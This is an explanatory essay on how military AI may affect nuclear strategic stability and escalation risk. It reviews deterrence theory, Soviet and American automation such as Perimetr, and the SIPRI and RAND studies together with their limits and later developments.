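# Documenting and analysing how AI could change nuclear risk

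## What strategic stability and nuclear risk mean, and where AI comes in

Nine states possess nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel (which neither confirms nor denies having them), North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that the eight states that declare their arsenals have all made artificial intelligence (AI) a priority. AI is a loose name for computing techniques that perform tasks that once required human thought, such as recognising objects or translating a text. Researchers have produced a small but growing body of work on whether the military use of AI makes nuclear war more or less likely. Most of the arguments depend on two older terms, strategic stability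 and nuclear risk, and strategists and governments have never agreed on what strategic stability means.

### Deterrence and the second strike

A state deters an attack when it convinces a possible attacker that it would lose more from the response than it could gain from the attack. Deterrence between two nuclear-armed states is mutual because each can do the other unbearable damage. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose writings around 1960 shaped the field, recalled in the foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) that Americans took twelve years to see that a threat to retaliate works only if the retaliating forces can survive the attack. In 1957 a government panel, the Gaither Committee, found that American forces could not be relied on to survive one.

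A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. It depends on how many weapons would survive the attack rather than how many the state has in total. If a state has 200 missiles at known bases and a surprise attack would destroy 190, it can threaten to retaliate with only ten. A state with 60 missiles, all on submarines that nobody can find, can threaten to retaliate with all 60. In a crisis, the first state's leaders would also have a strong incentive to fire their missiles before the attack arrived. A counterforce attack is one that targets an opponent's nuclear forces and the systems that direct them.

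The United States responded by keeping some of its bombers in the air, scrapping missiles that could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and moving to hardened silos and submarines. Schelling also recalled a Senate hearing at which the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said he was pleased that the Soviet Union was making its own forces invulnerable. When some senators asked why he did not want the enemy to be vulnerable, he answered that Soviet leaders would never think of attacking unless they thought they were vulnerable themselves.

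### One term, several meanings

McNamara's answer reflects the narrow sense of strategic stability, in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first or to build up its nuclear forces. The part that concerns first use is called crisis stability, and it can fail even when nobody wants a war. The leaders of one state know that a first strike by the other side would destroy most of their weapons. They also know that the other side's leaders have the same worry and might strike because of it. This makes waiting even more dangerous, and the other side can follow the same reasoning. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

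Arms race stability concerns the incentive to enlarge nuclear forces. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst who wrote a chapter of Colby and Gerson, treats it as the same phenomenon as crisis stability, but over a longer timescale. A government that fears for its forces can launch them within minutes, raise their alert level within hours or days, redeploy them over months or build more over years. His examples include October 1969, when China's defence minister, Lin Biao, put the country's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet attack, and 1962, when news of an American first-strike plan helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba.

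The term "strategic stability" is often used in wider senses. Acton cites three senses listed by Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the talks on the 2010 New START arms control treaty: the narrow one, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and a world in which states enjoy peaceful relations. Official usage shifts between them. *Stability by Any Other Name* (McDowell, 2025) shows how far Russian documents have moved from the 1990 joint statement in which Moscow and Washington first agreed on a meaning. Russia's 2010 military doctrine listed attempts to destabilise individual states alongside attempts to undermine strategic stability. McDowell thinks this probably referred to uprisings such as Ukraine's Orange Revolution. The 2014 doctrine added the hostile use of information technology, under the label "global and regional stability". According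 to Acton, Chinese writers have doubted whether the concept fits a relationship as unequal as China's with the United States.

SIPRI's definition of strategic stability changed within about a year. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) defined it as states' confidence that no adversary could undermine their deterrent. Boulanin and colleagues later treated that confidence as a precondition for stability, which they defined by the two incentives to strike first and to build up.

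Whether AI is found to harm strategic stability can depend on which of these definitions is used. If a government uses AI to flood a neighbouring country with fabricated news before an election, it damages strategic stability in the Russian usage that McDowell describes, but not in the narrow sense, because nobody's missiles become easier to destroy.

Even those who prefer a narrow definition disagree about a harder case, in which AI makes one state's conventional forces so strong that a weaker, nuclear-armed neighbour plans to use a nuclear weapon to stave off defeat. In the first of Warner's senses, crisis stability has fallen, because the neighbour has a new incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Acton would not count this case, because he limits the term to incentives that come from fear that the opponent is about to use nuclear weapons first. He does so because the remedies differ.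 Better-protected forces reduce that fear, whereas the weaker neighbour needs a better conventional balance. Acton's distinction is sound, but the slightly wider definition is safer for analysing AI. Michael Horowitz and Frank Sauer, both contributors to Boulanin's volume, see the greater danger in AI's conventional uses, and Acton's definition would leave out part of that danger. Analysts who use the wider definition can keep his distinction by stating which incentive is at work.

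Some historians doubt the whole approach. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, traces the early strategists' fears to Pearl Harbor and the July crisis of 1914, and argues that the strategists misread both. On the evidence historians now have, political decisions brought on those wars, and timetables and weapons mattered much less. Acton replied to earlier critics of this kind that the claim had always been conditional, holding only that vulnerable forces make matters worse if relations have already broken down. That seems right, but it means that a government can learn from a finding about stability how dangerous a crisis would be, and very little about how likely one is. Boulanin and colleagues accept something similar when they write that they can hardly imagine AI alone as the decisive trigger for nuclear use.

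### Why nuclear risk is a separate matter

Nuclear risk is the likelihood that someone uses nuclear weapons. It covers every path to use, including those nobody had a motive for, whereas strategic stability is about incentives. For example, a software fault in a communications network could, in rare conditions, send missile crews a valid launch order that no leader gave. Installing the software raises nuclear risk, but strategic stability does not change, because neither government knows about the fault and so neither has a new reason to strike first or build more weapons. Conversely, a government that expects submarine-hunting technology to improve over twenty years may order extra submarines now. This weakens arms race stability but may leave the chance of nuclear use this year unchanged.

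Sometimes a single measure improves strategic stability but increases nuclear risk, or the reverse. Acton gives the example of a state that disperses its mobile missiles during a crisis. Dispersal makes the missiles harder to destroy, which removes a reason to fire them early, but it also raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch, especially if leaders delegate launch authority to local commanders. Acton also notes that some American strategists argue the United States should be able to destroy a weaker opponent's nuclear forces outright. They concede that the opponent would then feel more pressure to fire first, but they still expect nuclear use to become less likely, because a leader facing defeat could no longer hope to coerce Washington with a few weapons. One can reject this argument, since it relies heavily on a frightened leader staying calm. But even stating it requires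 separate terms for stability and risk.

### From sensor to launcher

Besides warheads and missiles, a nuclear force includes an early-warning system made up of satellites, radars and analysts. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars on the ground track the missile later in its flight. Analysts then judge whether the signals come from an attack, a test, a space launch or a fault.

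If the analysts believe that an attack is under way, they alert commanders, who brief the leader with the authority to order a response. Any order goes in code to the crews of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, who check that it is genuine and carry it out. All of this may have to happen within minutes. A state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system consists of the people, procedures and equipment it uses to order, release or hold back nuclear weapons. The system must meet two competing requirements, which are to carry out a leader's order even under attack and never to launch a weapon without such an order.

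Alongside this chain, states carry out daily intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) to find and follow an opponent's forces. Good ISR reassures a government that no attack is coming. It also supplies the target list for counterforce, so the satellite images that reassure one state can alarm the state being watched. AI could be used in ISR, at any point in the chain, and in the conventional forces around them.

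### Three ways a conflict escalates

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, here up to the use of nuclear weapons. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, examines how leaders can manage it. The summary in Small Wars Journal (2008) lists three mechanisms of escalation.

A government losing a conventional war might deliberately escalate by firing one nuclear weapon at a remote target to frighten its enemy into stopping.

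Accidental escalation results from an unplanned event, such as a technical failure or an unauthorised launch. For example, a faulty component in a warning centre could falsely indicate a missile attack, leading the state to retaliate.

Inadvertent escalation begins with a deliberate act that crosses a line the actor did not know the opponent had drawn. For example, pilots in a conventional war might bomb a radar they think is part of the opponent's air defences. If the opponent also uses that radar to watch for nuclear missiles, it could mistake the loss for the start of a nuclear attack. The political scientist Barry Posen, whom Boulanin and colleagues follow, described inadvertent escalation in 1982 as the unintended result of a decision to fight a conventional war.

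Crisis stability most directly affects deliberate nuclear use, which requires someone to conclude that firing first is better than waiting. It also affects the other routes to nuclear use. For example, a leader who trusts that the country's submarines would survive an attack can wait when an alarm is doubtful. If the country relies on missiles that are exposed to attack, its leader has a strong reason to believe the alarm.

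### Machine learning, autonomy and language models

Most recent progress in AI comes from machine learning, which fits software to data instead of having people write each rule by hand. To make a program that spots missile launchers in satellite pictures, engineers start with a general-purpose program that has many adjustable numbers. They feed it labelled pictures, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the program's answers match the labels. The finished program links pixels to labels statistically and contains no information about what a launcher is for. Such programs can search far more material than any staff of analysts could.

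Machine-learning systems are typically brittle, meaning that their performance can collapse on inputs that differ from their training data. Boulanin and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which changes too slight for the human eye to see made an image-recognition system mislabel a picture completely. In another, from 2015, researchers produced pictures that meant nothing to people but that the software identified as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence. Image recognition has improved greatly since, so these results are a poor guide to today's error rates. But the underlying problem is extreme in nuclear warning, because there is no record of a real nuclear missile attack from which a program could learn. Simulated attacks can fill the gap only to the extent that their designers correctly guess what a real one would look like. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research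 Agency writes in Boulanin's volume that many key military problems lack data and that simulations may not capture them.

Machine-learning systems are also opaque. Engineers can observe the inputs and outputs but struggle to explain how one led to the other. Good results on a thousand test cases therefore give limited assurance about a new kind of case, and in 2020 Boulanin and colleagues knew of no reliable mathematical method for verifying such systems. An officer with a few minutes to accept or reject a warning would find it hard to use a program well without knowing the basis for its output.

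Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input while it does so. It does not require machine learning. Devices that follow fixed if-then rules can also act alone, and armed forces used them long before the present wave of AI. Machine learning has allowed machines to operate alone in more environments, such as changing water where an unmanned vessel has to follow a submarine. Boulanin and colleagues separate three questions that are often confused: how much a human is involved, how sophisticated the machine's decision-making is, and which functions it performs alone. The last question matters a great deal for nuclear forces because a missile that steers itself after a human has ordered the launch and a system that issues the launch order are both autonomous in some respect, but only the second removes the human decision to launch.

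Language models are machine-learning systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Further training turns them into assistants that summarise documents, answer questions, write computer code and propose plans, and developers increasingly connect them to other software so that they can also carry out tasks. Boulanin and colleagues, writing before such assistants came into wide use, described language processing as voice and speech recognition. The change matters because much of the work between the sensor and the leader consists of reading reports and drafting advice. A language model used there would be a decision-support system, software that sorts information or recommends actions to a person who decides. Unlike an image classifier, it can produce a fluent but entirely false account, and a small change in the wording of a question can change its answer.

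Because all of this technology is software, nobody can photograph it the way satellites photograph missile silos, or count it the way inspectors count launchers against a treaty limit. A drone looks the same from above after a software update, so a rival government has to guess what it can now do. Boulanin argues that in deterrence, what a government believes about its enemy's capability matters as much as the capability itself, so a state might change its doctrine or rush untested technology into service merely because it believes that a rival's AI could defeat its retaliatory forces. AI can therefore weaken strategic stability even if it does not work or does not exist.

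Almost all the nuclear concepts in this account date from the 1950s and 1960s, and machine learning is nearly as old. Yet in May 2019 SIPRI's director, Dan Smith, wrote in the preface to Boulanin's volume that nobody had systematically documented or analysed how the new technologies might affect strategic stability and nuclear risk. Why did the study of the subject start so late, and what must a study cover before anyone should rely on its conclusions?

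## What had been studied by 2019, and why so little

Smith wrote that the potential impact of "these developments" had "not yet been systematically documented and analyzed". Research reports often open with a claim like this, and few readers check it. Checking it means first working out what kind of study would contradict it, then looking for one, though failing to find one would not prove the claim. The search has to include the terms earlier researchers would have used, because a subject's vocabulary often changes and a search using only current terms can miss older work.

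### What Smith claimed

"These developments" were six technologies: AI, robotics, quantum technology, nanotechnology, biotechnology and digital fabrication. The word "systematically" leaves room for scattered earlier work. Documenting which submarine-hunting drones navies have is a separate task from analysing how such drones would affect deterrence, and either can be done without the other. For AI in particular, Smith claimed that SIPRI's project was "a first attempt to present a nuanced analysis".

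SIPRI was less precise in its launch notice for Boulanin's volume, which called the impact of AI on nuclear strategy "a new aspect". Taken literally, that is wrong, because American researchers were already trying to use AI to target Soviet missiles in the 1980s.

Pointing out a gap in the literature also helps whoever does it, because a gap is a reason to fund a project. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funded SIPRI's two-year project, "Mapping the impact of machine learning and autonomy on strategic stability". This doesn't discredit Smith's claim, but it is a reason to look at other people's work before accepting it.

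### The SIPRI project

SIPRI held regional workshops in Stockholm (May 2018), Beijing (September 2018) and Colombo (February 2019), and another in New York that brought the regions together. The organisers wanted AI experts and nuclear specialists to learn about each other's subjects, and people from different parts of the world to compare views. They also asked participants to identify how AI might change strategic relations in each region, hypothesising that the effect would differ between the Euro-Atlantic area, East Asia and South Asia. Most of the experts in Stockholm came from Europe, Russia and the United States, but some came from China, India, Israel and Pakistan.

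Each regional workshop led to a volume of essays. Boulanin's volume on the Euro-Atlantic area appeared in May 2019, Lora Saalman's on East Asia in October 2019 and Petr Topychkanov's on South Asia in April 2020. For the final report of June 2020, Boulanin and colleagues combined the workshops' conclusions with their own data on what the nuclear-armed states were developing. The volumes mainly collect expert opinion, so the final report is the closest the project comes to documentation.

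### Automation in the Cold War

Both superpowers began automating parts of their nuclear forces and air defences decades before machine learning became useful. John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research reviews this history in Boulanin's volume. In the 1950s the US Air Force tried out the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a computer-controlled system for shooting down Soviet bombers. SAGE lost much of its purpose when the Soviet Union deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles, which fly mostly outside the atmosphere and are hard to shoot down. The United States also automated some of the planning for sending launch orders, and both sides automated parts of early warning to give their leaders more time to decide.

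Missile defence and early warning drove much of Soviet computer science. Topychkanov, who wrote the chapter on Russia, cites an assessment that research in these two fields cost more between the 1950s and the early 1970s than the Soviet missile and space programmes combined. After a 1972 treaty with the United States limited missile defences, Moscow moved money into command and control. In 1974 the Soviet government ordered work on Perimetr, a system meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership or cut its communications. It entered service in 1985.

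Boulanin and colleagues describe Perimetr as a system that passed authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker if three conditions held: someone had switched the system on, a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil, and the link to the General Staff's war room was dead. It was meant to relieve the pressure on Soviet leaders to fire on an uncertain warning, since they could switch it on and wait. But they kept it secret from the United States, so it could not deter an American attack.

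Published accounts disagree about much of the rest:

- Borrie separates Perimetr, a set of rockets that would broadcast launch orders by radio, from a wider command system that Western writers call Dead Hand.
- Topychkanov avoids the name Dead Hand because he finds no support for it in open Russian sources. He describes Perimetr as the whole system. It requests a yes or no from the General Staff, then from the leader's nuclear briefcase, then from any command centre of the missile forces, and starts retaliation only if none of them answers.
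- Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a study for RAND, take Dead Hand to be a fully automatic version that Soviet leaders considered and apparently rejected. On their account, Perimetr is the version the Soviet Union built, and it always required a human.

Topychkanov also reports a dispute over whether the full system ever worked. According to a standard reference book on Russian nuclear forces, only the rockets did. Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the missile forces, said in 2009 that the whole system was operational and that Russia kept upgrading it. According to Topychkanov, Russia froze it in 1995, and in 2011 the commander of the missile forces confirmed that it was running again. Russian state media have repeatedly claimed that it uses some kind of AI, but Boulanin and colleagues could not determine whether it does. Perimetr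 is the world's best-known case of nuclear automation, and experts still disagree about whether a person has to act before it orders a launch. A less famous system in a more secretive state would be even harder to document.

The United States had similar signal rockets but never connected them to an automatic trigger, because officials feared an accident. In the late 1980s, a separate US research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment used expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. According to Geist and Lohn, the project aimed to turn reconnaissance data on Soviet mobile missile launchers into targeting plans for B-2 bomber crews to carry out. The United States was therefore working on AI for counterforce some thirty years before SIPRI's project.

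Historians had written about much of this subject by 2019, but under headings such as command and control or military computing, so a search for "machine learning" and "nuclear" would have missed most of their work. However, this older literature covers only two states and mostly describes machines that followed fixed rules.

### The first studies of machine learning and nuclear weapons

In one of his own footnotes, Boulanin lists six "notable studies", all from 2017 and 2018, among what he calls "sparse examples". Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017), argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, in "Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability" (2017), warned of an arms race in autonomous weapons and of machines reacting to one another too fast for people to step in.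 Michael Horowitz, in "Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power" (2018), compared AI to enabling technologies such as electricity and asked how its spread would shift military power. Kenneth Payne (2018) asked whether AI amounted to a revolution in strategic affairs. The other two were a think-tank report by Horowitz and colleagues and the RAND study by Geist and Lohn.

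Other footnotes in the same volume cite at least two more studies from 2018, one by Pavel Sharikov on AI, cyberattack and nuclear weapons and one by Saalman on AI and China's nuclear posture. The literature was therefore a little larger than Boulanin's list suggests, but still small enough to read in a week.

### RAND's three workshops

RAND's study was the closest of the six to SIPRI's question. Edward Geist, a historian of Russia, and Andrew Lohn, an engineer, wrote it after workshops in May and June 2017 on how AI might affect nuclear security by 2040.

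Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, attended the first workshop, in Santa Monica. The organisers assumed that future politics would be easier to predict than future AI, so they began with four political scenarios. In the first, Russia gains a clear lead in strategic weapons. In the second, China reaches parity with Russia and the United States. In the third, Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw. In the fourth, a collapsing North Korean regime attacks its neighbours. Participants specified the forces each state would have and looked for where AI would be useful. The second workshop, in San Francisco, had 19 participants, including prominent AI researchers and weapons experts from the national laboratories. The third, near Washington, had 15, including officials from the US Army, the Pentagon and the State Department. They discussed how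 to respond to the problems raised at the first two workshops.

Geist and Lohn sorted the participants' differing views into three camps. "Complacents" thought the dangerous tasks would remain too hard for AI, because the data were poor and a machine could not reliably tell real launchers from decoys. "Alarmists" expected AI to make existing forces vulnerable, and added that rivals only had to believe it could for stability to suffer. "Subversionists" stressed how easily an opponent can trick a machine-learning system. This can help stability, because a state that can fool the software used to find its missiles keeps its second-strike capability. It can also harm stability, because an attacker who expects to fool a warning system may be tempted to strike first.

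The first of the study's two cases is tracking mobile missile launchers. A RAND model showed that recognising a launcher is not enough, because it can drive away while the weapon is in flight. Covering one launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads on missiles with a ten-minute flight time, or five 100-kiloton warheads. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would be enough, and from very close range even conventional weapons might work. So AI would threaten the launchers mainly in combination with weapons based close to them. Arms control could reduce this threat, since states could verify an agreement to keep such weapons at a distance.

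In the second case, a program advises leaders on escalation but has no connection to the launchers. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI could play parts of a military wargame better than people. Leaders would then probably rate its advice at least as highly as a human adviser's. Their trust might be misplaced, because the program, like warning software, would lack real cases to learn from. An enemy would also have a strong reason to hack it, corrupt its training data, or move troops and issue statements in a pattern that it would misread. Some participants could not imagine leaders accepting such advice, while others easily could, and the divide seemed generational to Geist and Lohn. The most optimistic proposal was to give the opponent a copy of the program. Each side would then know what the other would treat as grounds for escalation, though the opponent could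 also use this knowledge to act as aggressively as possible without providing those grounds.

The number of people in each camp means little because RAND chose the participants, and Geist and Lohn suspected that Complacents were underrepresented, since the AI engineers who came cared more about safety than most in their field. Readers can judge most of the arguments on their merits, but the figures for mobile launchers come from unpublished research that outsiders cannot check. The study documents some Cold War history and a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone, but it does not systematically record what each nuclear-armed state had adopted.

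### Whether the claim holds

Smith was right about documentation, since none of these works recorded, state by state, where AI had entered nuclear forces. The closest was SIPRI's own 2017 survey of autonomy in weapon systems, by Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, which was part of the debate on conventional weapons. Smith's claim about analysis is weaker and holds only because it includes the word "systematically". By the end of 2018, scholars had already set out the main arguments about counterforce, machine-speed escalation, misplaced trust and false beliefs about a rival's AI.

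Boulanin's volume did not fill the gap either. It has chapters on the nuclear forces of only two states, and these are hard to compare because the American chapter is about machine learning and the Russian one is mainly about autonomy. Boulanin and colleagues filled the gap a year later with a table of adoption for each of eight states.

Smith was writing about six technologies, so work on emerging technologies in general is also a fair test of his claim. Two prominent examples appeared soon after his preface. Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge introduced a 2019 journal issue on emerging technologies and strategic stability in peacetime, crisis and war. In "New Technologies and Strategic Stability" (2020), Christopher Chyba proposed judging any technology by how fast it advances and spreads, what it does to deterrence and defence, and whether it directly affects decisions in a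 crisis. He applied these criteria to AI, hypersonic weapons and anti-satellite weapons. Chyba's essay is systematic analysis. It came too late to refute Smith, but anyone who repeated his sentence after 2020 would have been half wrong. Neither work records adoption state by state.

### Why there was so little

Little had been studied by 2019 largely because the advances in machine learning that made the question urgent date from the 2010s, and nuclear forces adopt new computing slowly. A 2016 government audit found that the US armed forces were still using eight-inch floppy disks to coordinate nuclear operations, and the Pentagon reportedly replaced them only in 2019. For most of the decade there was probably little machine learning in nuclear forces to document. But this does not explain why scholars, once they took up the subject in 2017, produced arguments but no documentation.

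Official secrecy explains that better. Borrie points out that nuclear-armed states reveal little about their current or planned warning and command systems, and Boulanin and colleagues found little detail in official sources about the role states saw for AI in their nuclear forces. There is strong evidence for this explanation, including the confusion over Perimetr. Secrecy explains the lack of analysis much less well, because RAND's participants needed no secret documents to work out that a mobile launcher can move away from an incoming missile.

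The United Nations debate on autonomous weapons drew attention away from nuclear risk. Since the mid-2010s, governments have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which does not cover nuclear arms. Boulanin observed that much of the research on military AI was connected to those talks, which concentrated on the humanitarian risks of using autonomous weapons in war. Boulanin and colleagues later gave the treaty's scope as one reason why the effects of military AI outside armed conflict had received too little attention. This is plausible, because researchers tend to write about questions that diplomats are negotiating. But the treaty did not prevent research on nuclear stability, and Altmann and Sauer moved from studying autonomous weapons to that question.

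AI researchers and nuclear specialists also rarely worked together. The best evidence comes from RAND's workshops. Of the 19 people at the second, seven described their field as AI, five as national security, and only three as both. The participants disagreed about whether AI could track an opponent's retaliatory forces. A subgroup dominated by nuclear specialists thought it could. Another, which included a leading expert on software that generates realistic fakes, replied that the state being tracked could use such techniques to hide its launchers. A nuclear strategist working alone could easily have missed this objection. The third workshop discussed the same point but reached no consensus, which Geist and Lohn thought was possibly because most participants did not know the technical details.

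Popular images of AI are a weaker explanation. In the late 1950s, the strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine", a computer that would retaliate automatically, as an example of how not to conduct nuclear strategy. Novels took up the idea, as did films such as *Colossus* (1970), *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984). Boulanin argues that such stories, along with exaggerated headlines, hide what the technology can and cannot do and make discussion unproductive, even among well-informed policymakers. He may be right that they lowered the quality of the debate, but he offers no survey of what policymakers believed. Films about computers starting nuclear wars also seem unlikely to have made scholars less interested in the subject.

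Finally, Boulanin and colleagues complained that the literature was small and that much of it was "Western-centric" and abstract. The Western focus and the abstraction were part of the gap in research, and they also helped it persist. All six studies in Boulanin's footnote came from American, British or German institutions. Researchers there had less reason to ask what Pakistan or India was buying, and they could make general arguments about "a nuclear-armed state" without finding out. SIPRI designed its regional workshops to correct this.

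### Which causes remain in 2026

The literature has grown a great deal since 2019, but parts of the subject remain little studied. In a 2025 SIPRI paper, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer still described the influence of military AI on the risk of nuclear escalation as "relatively underexplored", even where the AI is outside nuclear systems. Lack of contact between the two professions is now a weaker explanation, because several research centres publish on AI and nuclear weapons together. The Western bias has lasted longer. Nearly all the research cited in the opening sections of the 2025 paper comes from American and European institutions, with a volume from New Delhi as an exception. There is no good evidence on whether popular images still mislead policymakers.

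The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons still does not deal with nuclear arms, but governments have discussed human control over the use of nuclear weapons elsewhere. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did so in a 2022 working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2024 the subject came up at an international summit on military AI in Seoul and at a meeting between Presidents Xi and Biden in Lima. These statements contribute much less to the study of AI in conventional forces, which Chernavskikh and Palayer chose as their focus.

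Of the obstacles to research, secrecy has changed least. According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have stated explicitly that they intend to keep decisions on nuclear use under human control. These statements cover only the decision itself, not what software sorts the radar data or drafts the briefing that a leader reads before deciding.

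## Whether to map the effects before the technology is in use

Despite this much secrecy, SIPRI's researchers chose to study AI's effect on nuclear weapons before AI systems had entered service and budgets, leaks or accidents had revealed something about them. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues conceded that any assessment could "only be speculative for now", but they thought it "not too early" to look for ways of limiting the harm. Enough time has passed to judge that choice by what has happened since.

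### Reasons to start early

Governments choose their nuclear forces decades ahead. Suppose a government must decide this year how many missile submarines to build, and they will enter service in ten years and patrol for thirty years after that. The government needs to forecast what a rival's sensors will be able to do in the 2050s, and what they can do today hardly matters. If it learns that the rival is funding AI research on tracking submarines, its forecast changes at once, and it may order more submarines even though the rival has deployed nothing and the research may fail.

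Boulanin and colleagues wrote that AI could affect strategic stability before it was fully developed, let alone deployed. They thought that even investment in AI with no nuclear purpose could make a rival fear for its second-strike capability, because outsiders easily misjudge what AI can do. They cited missile defence as a precedent, since Russia says it built new nuclear weapons in response to American defences. The precedent is imperfect because the United States already had some interceptors in place, and a government that wants new weapons anyway has good reason to blame its rival. The evidence for AI itself is thinner. Between 2017 and early 2018, 17 countries published a national AI strategy or announced a strategic policy on AI, so leaders were reacting to the technology before their armed forces had much of it. But publishing a strategy is a much smaller step than changing nuclear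 forces. The proposed mechanism is sound, but there is no clear case yet of AI affecting strategic stability before deployment.

Another reason to start early is that nuclear equipment stays in use for a long time. American nuclear forces used floppy disks until about 2019. All nine nuclear-armed states are now modernising their forces, according to Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer's 2025 paper for SIPRI. The precautions that Boulanin and colleagues listed include keeping AI-enabled early warning and ISR separate from command and control. Engineers can do this cheaply while they are still designing the network. Once it is running, separating the systems means replacing equipment, rewriting procedures and retraining crews, probably while the system stays on alert.

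Limits are also easier to agree on before anyone depends on what they forbid. A navy that has no autonomous drones in a particular sea gives up little by promising not to send any. Boulanin and colleagues suggested such limits on where autonomous reconnaissance craft may go and how long they may operate, as well as a legal ban on fully automated nuclear command and control. They noted that the ban would be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to read the software's code and no nuclear-armed state was likely to let them. They suggested that states could do without verification, as in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Leaving out verification makes an early agreement easier to reach but less valuable, since a state that later finds the forbidden system useful could build it in secret.

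### Reasons to wait

Sceptics can point to the conclusion by Boulanin and colleagues that AI might strengthen or weaken strategic stability, depending on the region and on which state adopted it. That gives an official little to act on. Boulanin and colleagues also described how AI research had gone through repeated "summers" of excitement and "winters" of disappointment and lost funding. Anyone who maps a technology's effects during a summer may spend years worrying about a capability that never arrives.

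A more troubling objection is that alarm can increase competition. If, as the argument for starting early assumes, a government may build more weapons merely because it believes that a rival's AI threatens its forces, then a study that spreads this belief can do harm whether or not it is true. Boulanin and colleagues found that Chinese and Russian official documents and expert commentaries often referred to what the United States was doing, and that both countries were giving priority to the same AI capabilities. Planners who watch a rival that closely could consult a list of destabilising uses of AI to decide what to buy.

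In *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk* (2020), the press release for SIPRI's report that year, Topychkanov warned against both overestimating the threat from AI and doing nothing. But the headline stated as fact that AI was contributing to nuclear risk, while the report said it was too early to determine the net effect. The year before, SIPRI had advertised Boulanin's volume as an investigation of why and how machine learning might become the focus of an arms race.

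Such publications probably don't influence defence ministries much. Ministries employ their own analysts, and the Pentagon published its AI plans without prompting from researchers in Stockholm. If independent researchers published nothing, officials would still hear about AI from the firms that sell it and the armed services that want it. The objection applies more to careless headlines than to the research.

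### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the harm is obvious, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Those who want to map AI's nuclear effects early and those who want to wait therefore both have a valid point, since delay makes the technology harder to change but too little is known yet to foresee its effects well.

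Waiting until the technology is in use is likely to teach us less in nuclear affairs than elsewhere. Road engineers can learn from thousands of crashes a year, but no two nuclear-armed states have fought a war with AI-assisted warning systems, and a state whose software produced a false alarm would probably keep it secret. Late changes may be easier than Collingridge's account suggests, because engineers can update software without rebuilding missile silos. How much easier depends on how far crews and procedures have adapted to the software.

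Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. On that view, an early study is useful if it identifies precautions that make sense under several possible futures. A rule that a human must order any nuclear launch is sensible whether AI advances quickly or slowly, while the value of a treaty on submarine-hunting drones depends on how that particular technology develops.

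### How the early predictions have fared

Boulanin and colleagues expected AI's entry into nuclear weapon systems to be "slow and steady". Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who published an analysis of AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on some of them, such as cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. In March 2026, however, the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they helped to interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, quoted the remark in a speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce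 the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

The two accounts are compatible if the commander meant the staff's analytical work and Scharre and Depp meant the systems that warn of an attack and transmit orders. The commander was also describing how Strategic Command was carrying out a Pentagon initiative for an "AI-first" workforce, and so had a reason to play up its use of AI. The prediction looks right for American launch systems, as far as outsiders can tell, but it was too cautious about the staffs around those systems.

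The prediction that AI alone would hardly trigger nuclear use has held so far, but it was almost impossible to disprove, because any nuclear war would also have a political cause. In SIPRI's press release, Saalman made the bolder claim that AI was unlikely to be "the trigger" at all. The six years since then without nuclear use are very weak evidence for her claim, because nobody had used a nuclear weapon in the previous 75 years either. Chernavskikh and Palayer ask the more useful question of whether AI creates new risks, worsens existing ones or changes how escalation works.

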